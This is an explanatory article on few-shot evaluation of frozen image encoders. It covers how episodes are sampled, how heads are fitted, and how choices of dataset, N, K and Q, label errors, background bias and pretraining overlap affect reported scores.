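# Few-shot evaluation of frozen features: sampling episodes, fitting logistic-regression heads and deciding how many episodes are enough

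## What few-shot evaluation of a frozen encoder measures

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers called the image's features. ResNet-50, long a standard encoder in vision research, outputs 2,048 of them. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights until images with similar content tend to get similar vectors. Some researchers pretrain with labels, such as "dog" or "truck", while others use self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels because the training task comes from the images themselves. Both methods aim to produce an encoder that people can reuse on images it wasn't trained on.

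Few-shot evaluation is one way to measure how reusable the encoder is. The evaluator keeps the encoder's weights frozen, fits a simple classifier on the features of a few labelled images from a new dataset, and measures its accuracy on other images. The evaluator repeats this with hundreds or thousands of other small samples and averages the results.

Few-shot evaluation uses only a few labelled images per class because labels are often scarce. Someone sorting photographs of diseased leaves may have only five examples of each disease. The encoder stays frozen partly because there is so little data to retrain it on. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) puts ResNet-50 at 23.5 million parameters, against perhaps 25 labelled images. Freezing the encoder also saves compute, since each image goes through it once and everything after that is arithmetic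 on stored vectors. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fitting a classifier on stored features took 0.1 seconds per dataset on average, and 4.5 seconds for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

The main attraction of freezing the encoder is that it isolates what is being tested. If the evaluator fine-tunes the encoder on the new labels, the final accuracy reflects the encoder, the fine-tuning recipe and how well the two suit each other. With frozen features and one fixed classifier, a difference between two scores comes from the features. Freezing the encoder also makes it possible to compare classifiers, usually called heads. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) does this by keeping one frozen encoder and varying the head.

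### One episode, step by step

An episode is one small classification problem. To build it, the evaluator draws N classes at random from the C classes in the dataset, then K images of each of those classes, then Q further images of each. The N × K images form the support set, which the evaluator uses with its labels to fit the head. The N × Q others form the query set, whose labels the evaluator uses only to score the head's predictions. Papers call this an N-way K-shot episode or task.

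In a 5-way 5-shot episode with Q = 15 on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs covering 200 species, the evaluator picks five species, fits the head on 25 labelled photographs and uses it to classify 75 new ones. Every query image belongs to one of the five species, so the episode doesn't test whether the head can reject birds of other species. If the head classifies 48 of the 75 correctly, the episode accuracy is 64%. The next episode uses another five species and a new head.

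Written out, with $A_t$ for the accuracy of episode t and T for the number of episodes:

$$A_t = \frac{\text{query images classified correctly in episode } t}{N \times Q}, \qquad \bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t$$

Papers report the mean $\bar{A}$. It estimates the average accuracy over all the episodes one could draw from that dataset with those settings, including both easy ones (a pelican, a hummingbird, a gull) and hard ones (five sparrows).

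A head that guesses gets 1/N of the queries right on average, so chance is 20% in a 5-way episode, and scores with different N aren't directly comparable. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016), which gave the field this format, tested a method that matches images pixel by pixel, without an encoder. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the same method scored 41.7% on 5-way 1-shot episodes and 26.7% on 20-way ones.

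### Why not just train a classifier on the whole dataset?

In a linear evaluation, the evaluator also freezes the encoder, but fits a single linear classifier over all C classes, using every training image, and scores it once on a fixed test set. Few-shot and linear evaluation don't always rank encoders in the same order, so one can't simply run whichever takes less compute.

Ericsson and colleagues ran both on the same frozen ResNet-50 encoders, thirteen self-supervised and one supervised. For the few-shot scores they used 5-way 20-shot episodes and a nearest-centroid head, which assigns each image to the class whose average feature vector is closest. The accuracies below, in percent, are for the supervised encoder and two of the strongest self-supervised ones on datasets of aircraft and car models.

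| Encoder | Aircraft, linear | Aircraft, few-shot | Cars, linear | Cars, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 43.59 | 68.90 | 44.92 | 82.72 |
| BYOL | 53.87 | 62.65 | 56.40 | 71.01 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 54.49 | 54.68 | 58.60 | 69.50 |

The supervised encoder trails by ten points or more in the linear columns and leads by six or more in the few-shot ones. Supervised features may be better when labels are scarce, but the two evaluations also differ in the head and in the number of classes it must tell apart. A linear classifier on the aircraft data has to separate all 100 aircraft types, including nearly identical ones, while five types drawn at random will often include no such pairs. So the few-shot score may depend on how well the features separate classes coarsely, and the linear score on fine detail that only shows up with plenty of labels. The table isn't enough to tell which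 explanation is right. It does show that a few-shot score depends on the dataset, the head, N and K as well as the encoder, and that it is not a substitute for linear evaluation.

Some "few-shot" results don't come from episodes. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* follows a common benchmark for encoders trained on images with captions, which uses 1 to 16 labelled images of every class in the dataset, the official test split, and three random seeds. A 16-shot ImageNet result on this benchmark is for a thousand-way problem, so it isn't comparable to a 5-way 16-shot score.

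### Where the format came from

Episodes began as a way of training networks. Vinyals and colleagues wanted a network that could learn a new class from one example. They held that "test and train conditions must match", so they used episodes for both. At each training step they sampled a few classes, a small support set and a batch of further images, and adjusted the network to label the batch correctly given the support set. They tested the network on classes not used in training. They also built miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 small images each and became the field's usual benchmark.

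Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, kept the episodes and simplified the classifier. Their network averages the support vectors of each class into a prototype and gives each query the label of the nearest one. On miniImageNet it reached 49.42% accuracy at one shot and 68.20% at five, averaged over 600 test episodes. They relaxed the principle that training and test episodes should match, training on 20-way and 30-way episodes and testing on 5-way ones.

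The obvious control experiment is to train without episodes. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) pooled all the training classes into one ordinary classification problem, trained a network on it, froze the network, and fitted a new logistic-regression head (a linear classifier that outputs class probabilities) on the support set of each test episode. With a small four-layer network like the one Snell and colleagues used, accuracy on miniImageNet was 55.25% at one shot and 71.56% at five. A larger network reached 62.02% and 79.64%, about the same accuracy as MetaOptNet, one of the strongest methods trained on episodes, which reached 62.64% and 78.63%. On FC100, a harder benchmark made from the small photographs in CIFAR-100, the plain approach was more accurate than MetaOptNet by 1.5 points at one shot and 3.6 at five.

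Tian and colleagues got 61.1% on 1-shot miniImageNet with a frozen network, while another team had reported 57.73% after fine-tuning the same architecture on each episode's support images. Tian and colleagues also found that self-supervised encoders did about as well as a supervised one. At five shots on miniImageNet, the supervised ResNet-50 scored 73.81% and the two self-supervised networks scored 73.04% and 73.87%.

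A year later, Laenen and Bertinetto's *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* explained part of the result for matching and prototypical networks. Splitting each training batch into support and query images throws away most of the pairwise comparisons in the batch, and networks trained on all the pairs did better. The paper's experiments don't cover methods that adapt the network's weights within each episode.

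Few people who run episodes today care whether anyone should train on them. They use episodes to test a frozen encoder, which can come from anywhere. In *RepICL* (2026), for instance, the comparison methods include a logistic regression fitted to the frozen features of each episode's support set, with almost all settings left at the defaults of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for such classifiers. Some benchmarks use a looser version of this format. *ShellfishNet* (2026), a benchmark of marine molluscs, compares five encoders over 90 fixed support sets and always scores them on the same 3,958 test images instead of drawing fresh queries each time.

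### A row of published scores

*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (Lee et al., 2021) gives a simple example of the test. Self-supervised methods such as SimSiam take two altered copies of the same picture, with different crops and shifted colours, and train the network to give both copies similar vectors. The network therefore learns to ignore colour, which is a problem for tasks such as identifying birds. Lee and colleagues added a second training task, AugSelf, in which the network also predicts how the two copies differ. They used the test to check whether the resulting features transfer better to new datasets.

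For one of their tests they took ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and froze them. They ran 2,000 episodes for each setting on three datasets: FC100, CUB200 and Plant Disease, which consists of leaf photographs. In each episode they fitted scikit-learn's logistic regression on the N × K support images, with no fine-tuning and no altered copies of the images to pad out the support set. The encoder pretrained with SimSiam alone, without AugSelf, scored as follows (accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals):

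| Dataset | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| FC100 | 36.19 ± 0.36 | 50.36 ± 0.38 |
| CUB200 | 45.56 ± 0.47 | 62.48 ± 0.48 |
| Plant Disease | 75.72 ± 0.46 | 89.94 ± 0.31 |

Lee and colleagues give N, K and T but not Q, the number of query images per class. Q was most likely 15. Laenen and Bertinetto call 15 standard, and Ericsson and colleagues used it. Gidaris, Bursuc and colleagues (2020) used it too, in *Learning Representations by Predicting Bags of Visual Words*, whose test on frozen features also used 2,000 five-way episodes. Any calculation about the table that needs Q therefore assumes Q = 15.

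On FC100, with one labelled image for each of five classes, the head got 36.19% of the query images right on average (top left cell). That is about 27 out of 75, where guessing would get 15. With five labelled images per class, it got about 38 out of 75. The ± is a 95% confidence interval for the mean over episodes, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy varies from one episode to the next. If Lee and colleagues used the usual formula, 1.96σ/√T, then ±0.36 over 2,000 episodes implies a standard deviation of about 8 points between episodes, so a single one-shot FC100 episode with an accuracy of 28% or 44% would not be unusual.

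The encoder is the same in all three rows, so the 40-point gap between FC100 and Plant Disease at one shot reflects a difference between the datasets. Comparisons within a row are safer. Four extra labelled images per class raise accuracy by 14 points on FC100, 17 on CUB200 and 14 on Plant Disease. Although FC100 and Plant Disease gain the same number of points, the error rate falls by less than a quarter on FC100 and by more than half on Plant Disease.

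The same encoder also shows how much a few-shot score can differ from that of a linear classifier trained on a full dataset. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear classifier on the whole training set of CIFAR-100, the dataset from which FC100 is made, and it reached 66.33%. That is 16 points higher than the 5-way 5-shot score on FC100, even though the classifier had to choose among 100 classes, where guessing gets 1%. It learned from 50,000 labelled images, while the few-shot head had only 25.

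To judge SimSiam from its six scores, a reader needs another encoder's scores on the same datasets with the same settings. AugSelf scored 39.37% on FC100 at one shot, three points above SimSiam, and their intervals are far apart. On CUB200 at one shot, an encoder pretrained with labels scored 46.57 ± 0.48 against SimSiam's 45.56 ± 0.47. That lead is one point and each score is uncertain by about half a point, so whether the labelled encoder is really better depends on which sources of uncertainty the ± includes.

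## Choosing the test datasets: FC100, CUB200 and Plant Disease

The supervised encoder leads SimSiam by one point on CUB200, but at one shot Lee and colleagues measured it three points behind on FC100 and almost seven behind on Plant Disease. Someone who tested only on birds would therefore pick a different encoder from someone who tested only on leaves. The ± doesn't reflect this difference, since it covers only the sampling of episodes from one dataset.

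So whoever runs or judges such an evaluation has to know what the datasets contain. These are the parts that Lee and colleagues drew their episodes from:

| | FC100 (test part) | CUB200 | Plant Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | animals and people | bird species | crop leaves, diseased or healthy |
| Classes (C) | 20 | 200 | 38 |
| Images in total | 12,000 | 11,780 | 54,305 |
| Images per class (M) | 600 | about 59 | 1,429 on average, very uneven |
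| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | varies | 256 × 256 |

### FC100

Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste (2018), in *TADAM*, made FC100 out of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 600 colour photographs, each only 32 pixels square. They wanted a second benchmark beside miniImageNet that would be quicker to run and harder. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five, such as flowers or insects. Oreshkin and colleagues divided the dataset by superclass, so that a network trained on roses wouldn't meet tulips in the test. The training part has 60 classes, and the validation and test parts have 20 each. (The main text of *TADAM* assigns five superclasses to the test part. The supplement lists four, which is the number that gives 20 classes.)

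FC100's four test superclasses are aquatic mammals, insects, medium-sized mammals and people. Each 5-way episode draws five classes from these four superclasses, so at least two classes always share one. The head therefore has to separate a similar pair, such as beaver and otter or girl and woman, in 32×32-pixel images, which makes low scores unsurprising.

FC100 closely resembles CIFAR-FS, which uses the same photographs but splits the classes differently, into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. *Meta-Generating Deep Attentive Metric for Few-shot Classification* (2020) tests on both. Both test sets have 20 classes of 600 images, and the results tables look alike, but the scores aren't comparable because CIFAR-FS is easier, as its training and test classes have more in common.

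Encoders that cope well with tiny images also have an advantage on FC100. Lee and colleagues tested both ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18, which they pretrained on the STL10 dataset. At one shot with SimSiam pretraining, ResNet-18 scores far below ResNet-50 on Plant Disease (58.13% against 75.72%) and CUB200 (37.97% against 45.56%), but about the same on FC100 (36.72% against 36.19%). The highest FC100 score in the whole comparison, 40.68%, also comes from a ResNet-18. The likely reason is image size. Lee and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on 224-pixel crops and ResNet-18 on 96-pixel crops, so FC100's 32-pixel images are closer to the size ResNet-18 was trained on. They didn't test this explanation, but a reader who wants an encoder for ordinary photographs should give FC100 less weight.

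### CUB200

CUB200 covers 200 bird species, mostly North American. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues extended the 2010 version and roughly doubled the number of images per species, using Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to filter the images. The TensorFlow catalogue lists 6,033 images for the 2010 version and 11,788 for the 2011 one. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also gives 11,788, while Lee and colleagues list 11,780 without explaining the difference. That difference hardly matters, but the choice of version does, because the 2010 one has only about 30 images per species.

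CUB200 tests fine distinctions, often of colour and markings. Lee and colleagues chose it and Plant Disease because AugSelf should help most where colour matters. That is a fair way to test their idea, but it means their three datasets aren't a neutral sample of the tasks an encoder might face.

They drew episodes from all 200 species, which they could do because their encoders hadn't trained on CUB200. The official split into 5,994 training and 5,794 test images can't be used to hold out classes, because every species appears in both sets. Researchers who train on birds need a split by species, and a common one uses 100 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. *A Survey of Deep Visual Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2023) describes a third arrangement, a benchmark in which researchers train on miniImageNet and three of four other datasets (birds, cars, places and plants), then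 test on the fourth.

All of these results appear under the name CUB, but they don't belong in the same table because the test species differ, and so does what the encoder has learned. A network trained on 100 bird species has learned which parts of a bird to attend to, so its accuracy on 50 further species measures something different from the accuracy of a network with no bird training.

Bird experts who checked CUB200 and ImageNet found label error rates of at least 4%. These errors do little harm when there is plenty of training data, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, but a one-shot head has only one image per class. If 4% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, the chance that a 5-way 1-shot support set has at least one wrong label is $1 - 0.96^5$, or about 18%. About 3 of the 75 query labels in an episode would also be wrong, so even a perfect classifier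 would score around 96%. Every encoder is tested on the same labels, so the errors mostly lower all scores together. They become a real problem once the best encoders score near 96%.

### Plant Disease

The leaf photographs come from the PlantVillage project. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained networks on 54,306 of them; Lee and colleagues count one fewer. The photographs cover 14 crops and 26 diseases. Each of the 38 classes combines a crop with its condition, such as potato with late blight or healthy blueberry.

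Many of these classes are easy to tell apart, because a grape leaf looks very different from a corn leaf. Ten of the 38 classes are tomato leaves, while five crops have a single class. In 36% of the possible 5-way episodes, all five classes belong to different crops, so a head could get every query right by recognising the crop alone. This is probably one reason the scores are so much higher than on CUB200.

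The classes are also very uneven in size. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, used 15 of them, with 152 images of healthy potato leaves but 3,209 of tomato leaves with yellow leaf curl virus. There are also fewer leaves than images, since the dataset often has several photographs of one leaf from different angles. Mohanty and colleagues kept all pictures they knew to be of the same leaf on one side of their train–test split. If an evaluator draws images at random for each episode, the same leaf may appear in both the support set and the query set.

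If each leaf has four photographs, repeated photographs of the same leaf inflate the average score only slightly. In a class of 1,429 images, a query then has a 0.2% chance of showing the same leaf as the one support image. Among the 152 healthy potato images, the chance is 2% at one shot and nearly 10% at five, but few episodes include that class. The repeats matter more for the width of the confidence interval, because they leave less independent data than the image count suggests.

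Other papers use the same PlantVillage photographs under the name CropDisease. It is one of four test datasets in the benchmark that Guo, Codella and colleagues introduced in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2019) to test encoders on images unlike their training data. *Florence* (2021), which introduced a large vision model from Microsoft, describes CropDisease as having all 38 classes, while *Reconstruction Target Matters in Masked Image Modeling for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2024) gives 43,456 images and 19 classes. The image count is 80% of the full dataset, so it is probably the training portion of an 80–20 split, and 19 is half of 38. Comparing a CropDisease score with a Plant Disease score therefore requires knowing which images and classes each set of episodes came from.

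The most serious flaw is in the backgrounds. The photographers picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black surface and used a single camera, on both sunny and cloudy days. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) reduced every picture to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middle of the sides, and trained a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on those alone. It labelled 49.0% of the test images correctly. As a control, Noyan did the same with handwritten digits on plain backgrounds and got 11.7% with ten classes, which is about chance. These edge pixels contain almost no information about disease, so the lighting and the backdrop must differ from class to class.

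Noyan compares the 49.0% with a chance level of 2.6%, which assumes classes of equal size. The largest class, orange leaves with citrus greening, holds about a tenth of the images, so a classifier that always predicted it would get about 10%. The main result is still far above that baseline, but a second result is weaker. Noyan found that the blurriness of the leaf alone, with the background removed, gave 10.0% accuracy, and concluded that removing backgrounds does not remove the bias, but that accuracy is no better than always predicting the largest class.

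Molhi and colleagues tested the backgrounds more directly. Their network classified 98.97% of the original images correctly, 96.62% with the background blacked out and 23.58% with the leaf blacked out. Always guessing the largest of their 15 classes would be right about 15.5% of the time, so the backgrounds helped only a little. However, they had trained this network on leaves with replaced backgrounds to break its reliance on them, and their masks left traces of the leaf's outline. The result is good evidence that such training works, but only weak evidence about how much an ordinary network relies on backgrounds.

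A frozen encoder has had no such training. Its features reflect the backdrop and lighting as well as the leaf, and a head fitted on five images per class will use whatever separates the classes. Relying on the backdrop or lighting can make a classifier fail on other images. Mohanty and colleagues' best network was 99.35% accurate on PlantVillage but got only about 31% of leaf pictures from the web right. A few-shot score of 90% doesn't show how much of it comes from lighting. An evaluator can find out by treating Noyan's eight pixels as an encoder's output and running them through the same episodes. If they score 60%, a real encoder's 76% is less impressive.

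### Scores in 2026

Recent models do much better than the 2021 encoders of Lee and colleagues. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced FewTrans, a benchmark of ten datasets, and ran 600 episodes on each. Two of the ten, Plant Disease and CIFAR-100 (the parent of FC100), share images with the datasets here. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of their ten encoders.

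| Encoder | Pretraining data | CIFAR-100 | Plant Disease | Flowers | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1 million images, labels | 74.3 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 51.7 |
| iBOT | ImageNet, 1 million images, no labels | 89.6 | 86.3 | 93.6 | 56.7 |
| BiT-R101 | ImageNet-21K, 14 million images, labels | 85.3 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| CLIP-base | 400 million images with captions | 94.9 | 77.2 | 96.9 | 78.8 |
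| DINOv2-base | 142 million images, no labels | 93.0 | 91.8 | 99.9 | 70.3 |

These scores can't be compared with those of Lee and colleagues, because Luo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights in every episode instead of using frozen features. Their episodes each had 2 to 15 classes, with up to 10 training images per class in unequal numbers. They also randomly set aside 8 of the 38 Plant Disease classes and 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and left them out of this comparison.

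One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much fine-tuning adds. They trained a linear head on CLIP's frozen image encoder and got 75.3% on Plant Disease, compared with 83.7% when they fine-tuned the encoder. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 83.7% frozen and 88.0% fine-tuned. The other encoders would probably also score some points lower than in the table if they were frozen.

### Test classes that pretraining already covered

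A few-shot score measures accuracy on new classes, as readers usually assume, only if those classes were absent from the encoder's pretraining data. Supervised pretraining pulls the feature vectors of each training class together and pushes them away from those of other classes. If goldfinch was a training class, the feature vector of a single goldfinch support image falls inside a tight cluster, and nearly every goldfinch query lands close to it. For a species missing from pretraining, the training objective did not push the network to form such a cluster.

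The average accuracy mixes classes seen in pretraining with new ones. If pretraining covered 30 of the 200 species in CUB200, 56% of 5-way episodes would include at least one of them, and the average would overstate accuracy on new species. Running more episodes would only narrow the confidence interval around the inflated average.

The FewTrans results suggest that some of the "new" test classes had already appeared in pretraining. BiT-R101 was trained on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, many of them plants and fungi. It scores 7 points higher than iBOT on photographs of fungi, 6 higher on flowers and 5 higher on Plant Disease, while on the other seven datasets it ranges from 4 points worse to 2 points better. The advantage is mainly on plants and fungi, as one would expect if the extra training images included the test classes, but the two networks also differ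 in architecture and in their use of labels, so this isn't proof.

Overlap might also explain why the supervised encoder of Lee and colleagues beats SimSiam only on birds, since supervised training uses labels and so would benefit most from familiar species. But ImageNet has about 60 bird species, and the encoder trained on a tenth of ImageNet's classes, so it probably saw about six of them. That seems like few species to explain the lead, which also has other possible causes. Scoring both encoders again without the shared species would show whether overlap explains it.

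FC100 is split by superclass, but this prevents overlap only between its own training and test parts. ImageNet has classes for beavers, otters, skunks and cockroaches, all of which are also in FC100's test part. Training an encoder on all of ImageNet therefore includes these classes, at a much higher resolution than in FC100.

Individual images can overlap as well. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some CUB200 photographs are also in ImageNet, without saying how many, and advises caution with any network pretrained on Flickr images. An evaluator who has the pretraining images can find and remove duplicates. If the training data is private, the only safe test is on photographs taken after the model was finished.

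### What a ceiling does to a comparison

On the Flowers dataset, BiT-R101 scores 99.6% and DINOv2-base 99.9%. Both scores are so close to 100% that a few unusual photographs could account for the difference. Luo and colleagues dropped Oxford Pets, Food101 and Caltech101 because modern models score near the maximum on them. By that standard, they should have dropped Flowers too.

Accuracy on the leaf photographs was already close to 100% by 2020. *Florence* reports that the winning method in a 2020 challenge on this benchmark scored 96.6% on 5-way 5-shot CropDisease episodes. The *Florence* model scored 97.7% in the same setting after being adapted to the task, and 99.6% with more labelled images per class.

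Even well below 100%, a ceiling squeezes the differences between encoders. Lee and colleagues added AugSelf to MoCo v2, another self-supervised method, and on Plant Disease it removed 18% of the errors at one shot and 19% at five. The improvement was therefore about the same size in both settings. In accuracy it looks much smaller at five shots:

| Plant Disease, 5-way | MoCo v2 | MoCo v2 with AugSelf | Gain in points |
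|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shot | 65.73 ± 0.49 | 71.80 ± 0.47 | 6.07 |
| 5 shots | 84.98 ± 0.36 | 87.81 ± 0.33 | 2.83 |

The five-shot comparison is weaker even though its ± is smaller, because the gain fell by more than half while the intervals shrank by less than a third. The problem gets worse as accuracy approaches 100%, because a growing share of the remaining errors comes from wrong labels and ambiguous pictures that no encoder could get right.

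A dataset can also be too hard to separate encoders well. On FC100 at one shot, the ten encoders of Lee and colleagues all score between 31% and 41%, where guessing gives 20%. On Plant Disease at one shot they range from 58% to 78%, with intervals only slightly wider, and despite its flaws this test separated the encoders best.

### Putting a set together

The test datasets should match the claim being made about the encoder. A team that wants an encoder for sorting birds needs CUB200 and perhaps other animal datasets, but not Plant Disease. A team claiming that an encoder is good in general needs datasets that range from similar to very different from the encoder's pretraining images. FC100, CUB200 and Plant Disease all consist of ordinary colour photographs, so they cover only the similar end of that range.

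The benchmark of Guo and colleagues, which researchers still use, covers a wider range of images. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) orders the benchmark's four datasets by distance from miniImageNet. CropDisease is the closest. Satellite images (EuroSAT) have no perspective, and chest X-rays (ChestX) also lack colour and don't show natural scenes. ISIC contains close-up images of skin lesions. The *Florence* model's five-shot scores are 97.7% on CropDisease, 90.0% on EuroSAT, 57.1% on ISIC and 29.3% on ChestX. Adding EuroSAT and ISIC to the three datasets here would be more informative than adding another set of flowers or pets. ISIC has only seven classes, though, so there are just 21 ways to pick five of them.

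Scoring the strongest encoder on a few dozen episodes of each candidate dataset before the main run is a useful check for datasets that are too easy. If accuracy is above about 95%, the evaluator can reduce K or increase N until encoders have room to differ, or drop the dataset. The smallest class also limits the episode size, because it must supply K + Q images. CUB200 has about 59 images per species, so it can't support 50-shot episodes with 15 queries per class, which need 65. Even a dataset with enough images per class may be too small for a narrow confidence interval to mean much, since the episodes will reuse the same images.

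The easiest way to check for overlap is to compare the dataset's class names with those of the pretraining data, if the model's makers have published them. If some classes match, it's better to report the score with and without them than to drop the dataset.

The write-up should state how many classes and images the episodes were sampled from, and whether these were the whole dataset or a held-out part. A line such as "Plant Disease, all 38 classes, 54,305 images" would have prevented most of the confusion over CropDisease.

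## Sampling the episodes

With the datasets chosen, the evaluator runs a short loop on each one. Most papers use the version that Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote out as pseudocode in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*. For a frozen encoder it looks like this:

1. Run every image in the dataset through the encoder once, always with the same resizing and cropping. Store the feature vectors with their class labels and file names.
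2. Pick N different classes at random from the C available.
3. In each of those classes, pick K + Q different images at random.
4. Put K of them in the support set and the other Q in the query set.
5. Fit a new head on the N × K support vectors.
6. Use the head to predict a class for each of the N × Q query vectors, and record the share it gets right as $A_t$.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are T episodes, then average the $A_t$.

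Step 1 saves most of the computing time because episodes reuse images. Lee and colleagues ran 12,000 episodes for their six SimSiam scores. At Q = 15, those episodes use 1.08 million images, counting repeats, but the three datasets contain only 78,085. The stored ResNet-50 features take up about 640 megabytes.

Preprocessing must be deterministic, and it should be the same for every encoder unless one needs its own input size. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* resizes images to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. This crop removes nearly a quarter of a 256-pixel leaf photograph, all of it at the edges. For their linear evaluations, Lee and colleagues resized the shorter side to 224 pixels, which keeps a square photograph whole. Either choice is reasonable, but edge pixels in this dataset contain some information about the class, so scores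 from the two pipelines may differ for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

The images within an episode must all be different, but the usual sampler draws each episode from the full dataset. On FC100, 2,000 five-shot episodes draw 200,000 images from a pool of 12,000, so each image appears about 17 times on average. This reuse doesn't bias the average accuracy, but the ± doesn't cover how much the result would change with a different set of test images.

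Lafargue and colleagues also describe a sampler that discards each image after use and stops when fewer than N classes have K + Q images left. It would get at most 120 five-shot episodes out of FC100. It can also change the average accuracy, because when classes differ in size, the small ones run out first and later episodes contain only large ones. That is probably why one encoder with a logistic-regression head scored 83.0% on a traffic-sign dataset with the usual sampler and 77.0% without reuse.

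There are too many possible episodes to run them all. There are $\binom{C}{N}$ ways to choose N classes from C, so five-way episodes have 15,504 possible class sets in FC100, 501,942 in Plant Disease and about 2.5 billion in CUB200. Covering every class set in FC100 would be feasible, but there are also more than 600 billion ways to choose five support images from just one of its classes.

### How N, K and Q change the score

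Adding classes makes an episode harder because there are more wrong classes to choose from. Ramalho, Sousbie and Peluchetti (2019) tested frozen features with between 5 and 100 classes per episode in *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification*. Accuracy fell for every encoder as the number of classes grew, but the ranking of the encoders stayed roughly constant. The study averaged only 25 episodes per setting. If episode accuracies spread by 8 points, as they seem to on one-shot FC100, each average is uncertain by about 3 points, so the experiment could only have detected large changes in the ranking.

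N also determines which mistakes the test can pick up. *Structured-Condensed Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2026) criticises 5-way and 10-way episodes for missing confusion among hundreds of classes. The objection is a strong one for CUB200. Two given classes land in the same episode with probability

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{C(C-1)}$$

Two similar tern species in CUB200 have a 1 in 1,990 chance of appearing together in a five-way episode, so 2,000 episodes test the pair about once. With 20 classes per episode, they would appear together about 19 times. FC100 has only 20 classes to sample from, so any two of them appear together in about 105 of 2,000 five-way episodes.

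Raising K makes episodes easier, but each increase helps less. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Methods Perform in Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning?*, pretrained a small network, ResNet-10, on miniImageNet, once with labels and once without. They froze both encoders and fitted a linear classifier in each of 600 five-way episodes. The table gives the self-supervised encoder's accuracy in percent, with its lead over the supervised encoder in brackets.

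| Dataset | 5 shots | 20 shots | 50 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CropDisease (leaves) | 88.09 (+2.73) | 94.95 (+2.11) | 96.27 (+1.63) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 81.10 (+2.53) | 88.54 (+3.19) | 91.40 (+2.46) |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 43.74 (+0.61) | 54.61 (+1.00) | 60.86 (+2.16) |
| ChestX (X-rays) | 26.80 (+1.30) | 32.90 (+2.32) | 37.05 (+3.68) |

On the leaves, 15 more images per class raise accuracy by 7 points, and the next 30 raise it by just over one. As K grows, the better encoder's lead shrinks on the leaves, where accuracy nears its maximum, and widens on the X-rays and skin lesions. Encoders are therefore easier to tell apart with fewer shots on easy datasets and with more shots on hard ones.

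K can also change which head looks best. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* compares a nearest-centroid head with a small trained network that adjusts the class averages to each query. On one-shot EuroSAT, the trained network was 2.07 points better, and it was better in all five training runs. At five shots it was 0.72 points worse on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

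Q, the number of query images per class, affects how coarse each episode's accuracy is, but not the expected score, as long as the head classifies each query on its own. In a 5-way episode, accuracy changes in steps of 1.3 percentage points with Q = 15 and 20 points with Q = 1. Larger query sets use more images, so the best Q depends on how many the dataset has.

### Equal or unequal classes

The episodes described so far have the same number of images in every class. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark built from ten image datasets, drops this constraint for the support set. Its sampler allows up to 50 classes and 500 support images per episode, and divides the support images roughly in proportion to the size of each class in the dataset. The query set stays balanced, with at most 10 images per class, so that accuracy on every class counts equally. According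 to *Beyond Simple Meta-Learning* (2022), most episodes have fewer than 10 classes, with fewer than 20 support images in each.

Luo and colleagues adapted this design for FewTrans, whose episodes have 2 to 15 classes and up to 10 support images per class, in unequal numbers. Tests of pretrained models had usually put all of a dataset's classes into one task, which leaves out small tasks with closely related classes. Those tests also used the same number of images for every class, which real users can't count on. Luo and colleagues chose the cap of 10 because Meta-Dataset's classes can average 20 support images or more, which they don't regard as few-shot. They wanted hundreds of episodes because earlier papers often scored a model on one to three samples. When they tested one encoder on single one-shot EuroSAT tasks, the 95% range of accuracy ran from below 50% to above 80%.

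These choices make the evaluation closer to practical use but the score harder to interpret. Random guessing scores 50% in a 2-way episode and 7% in a 15-way one, or about 17% on average when N is uniform between 2 and 15. The score also depends more on how well the head handles imbalance, since a logistic regression fitted on ten images of one class and one of another tends to favour the larger class.

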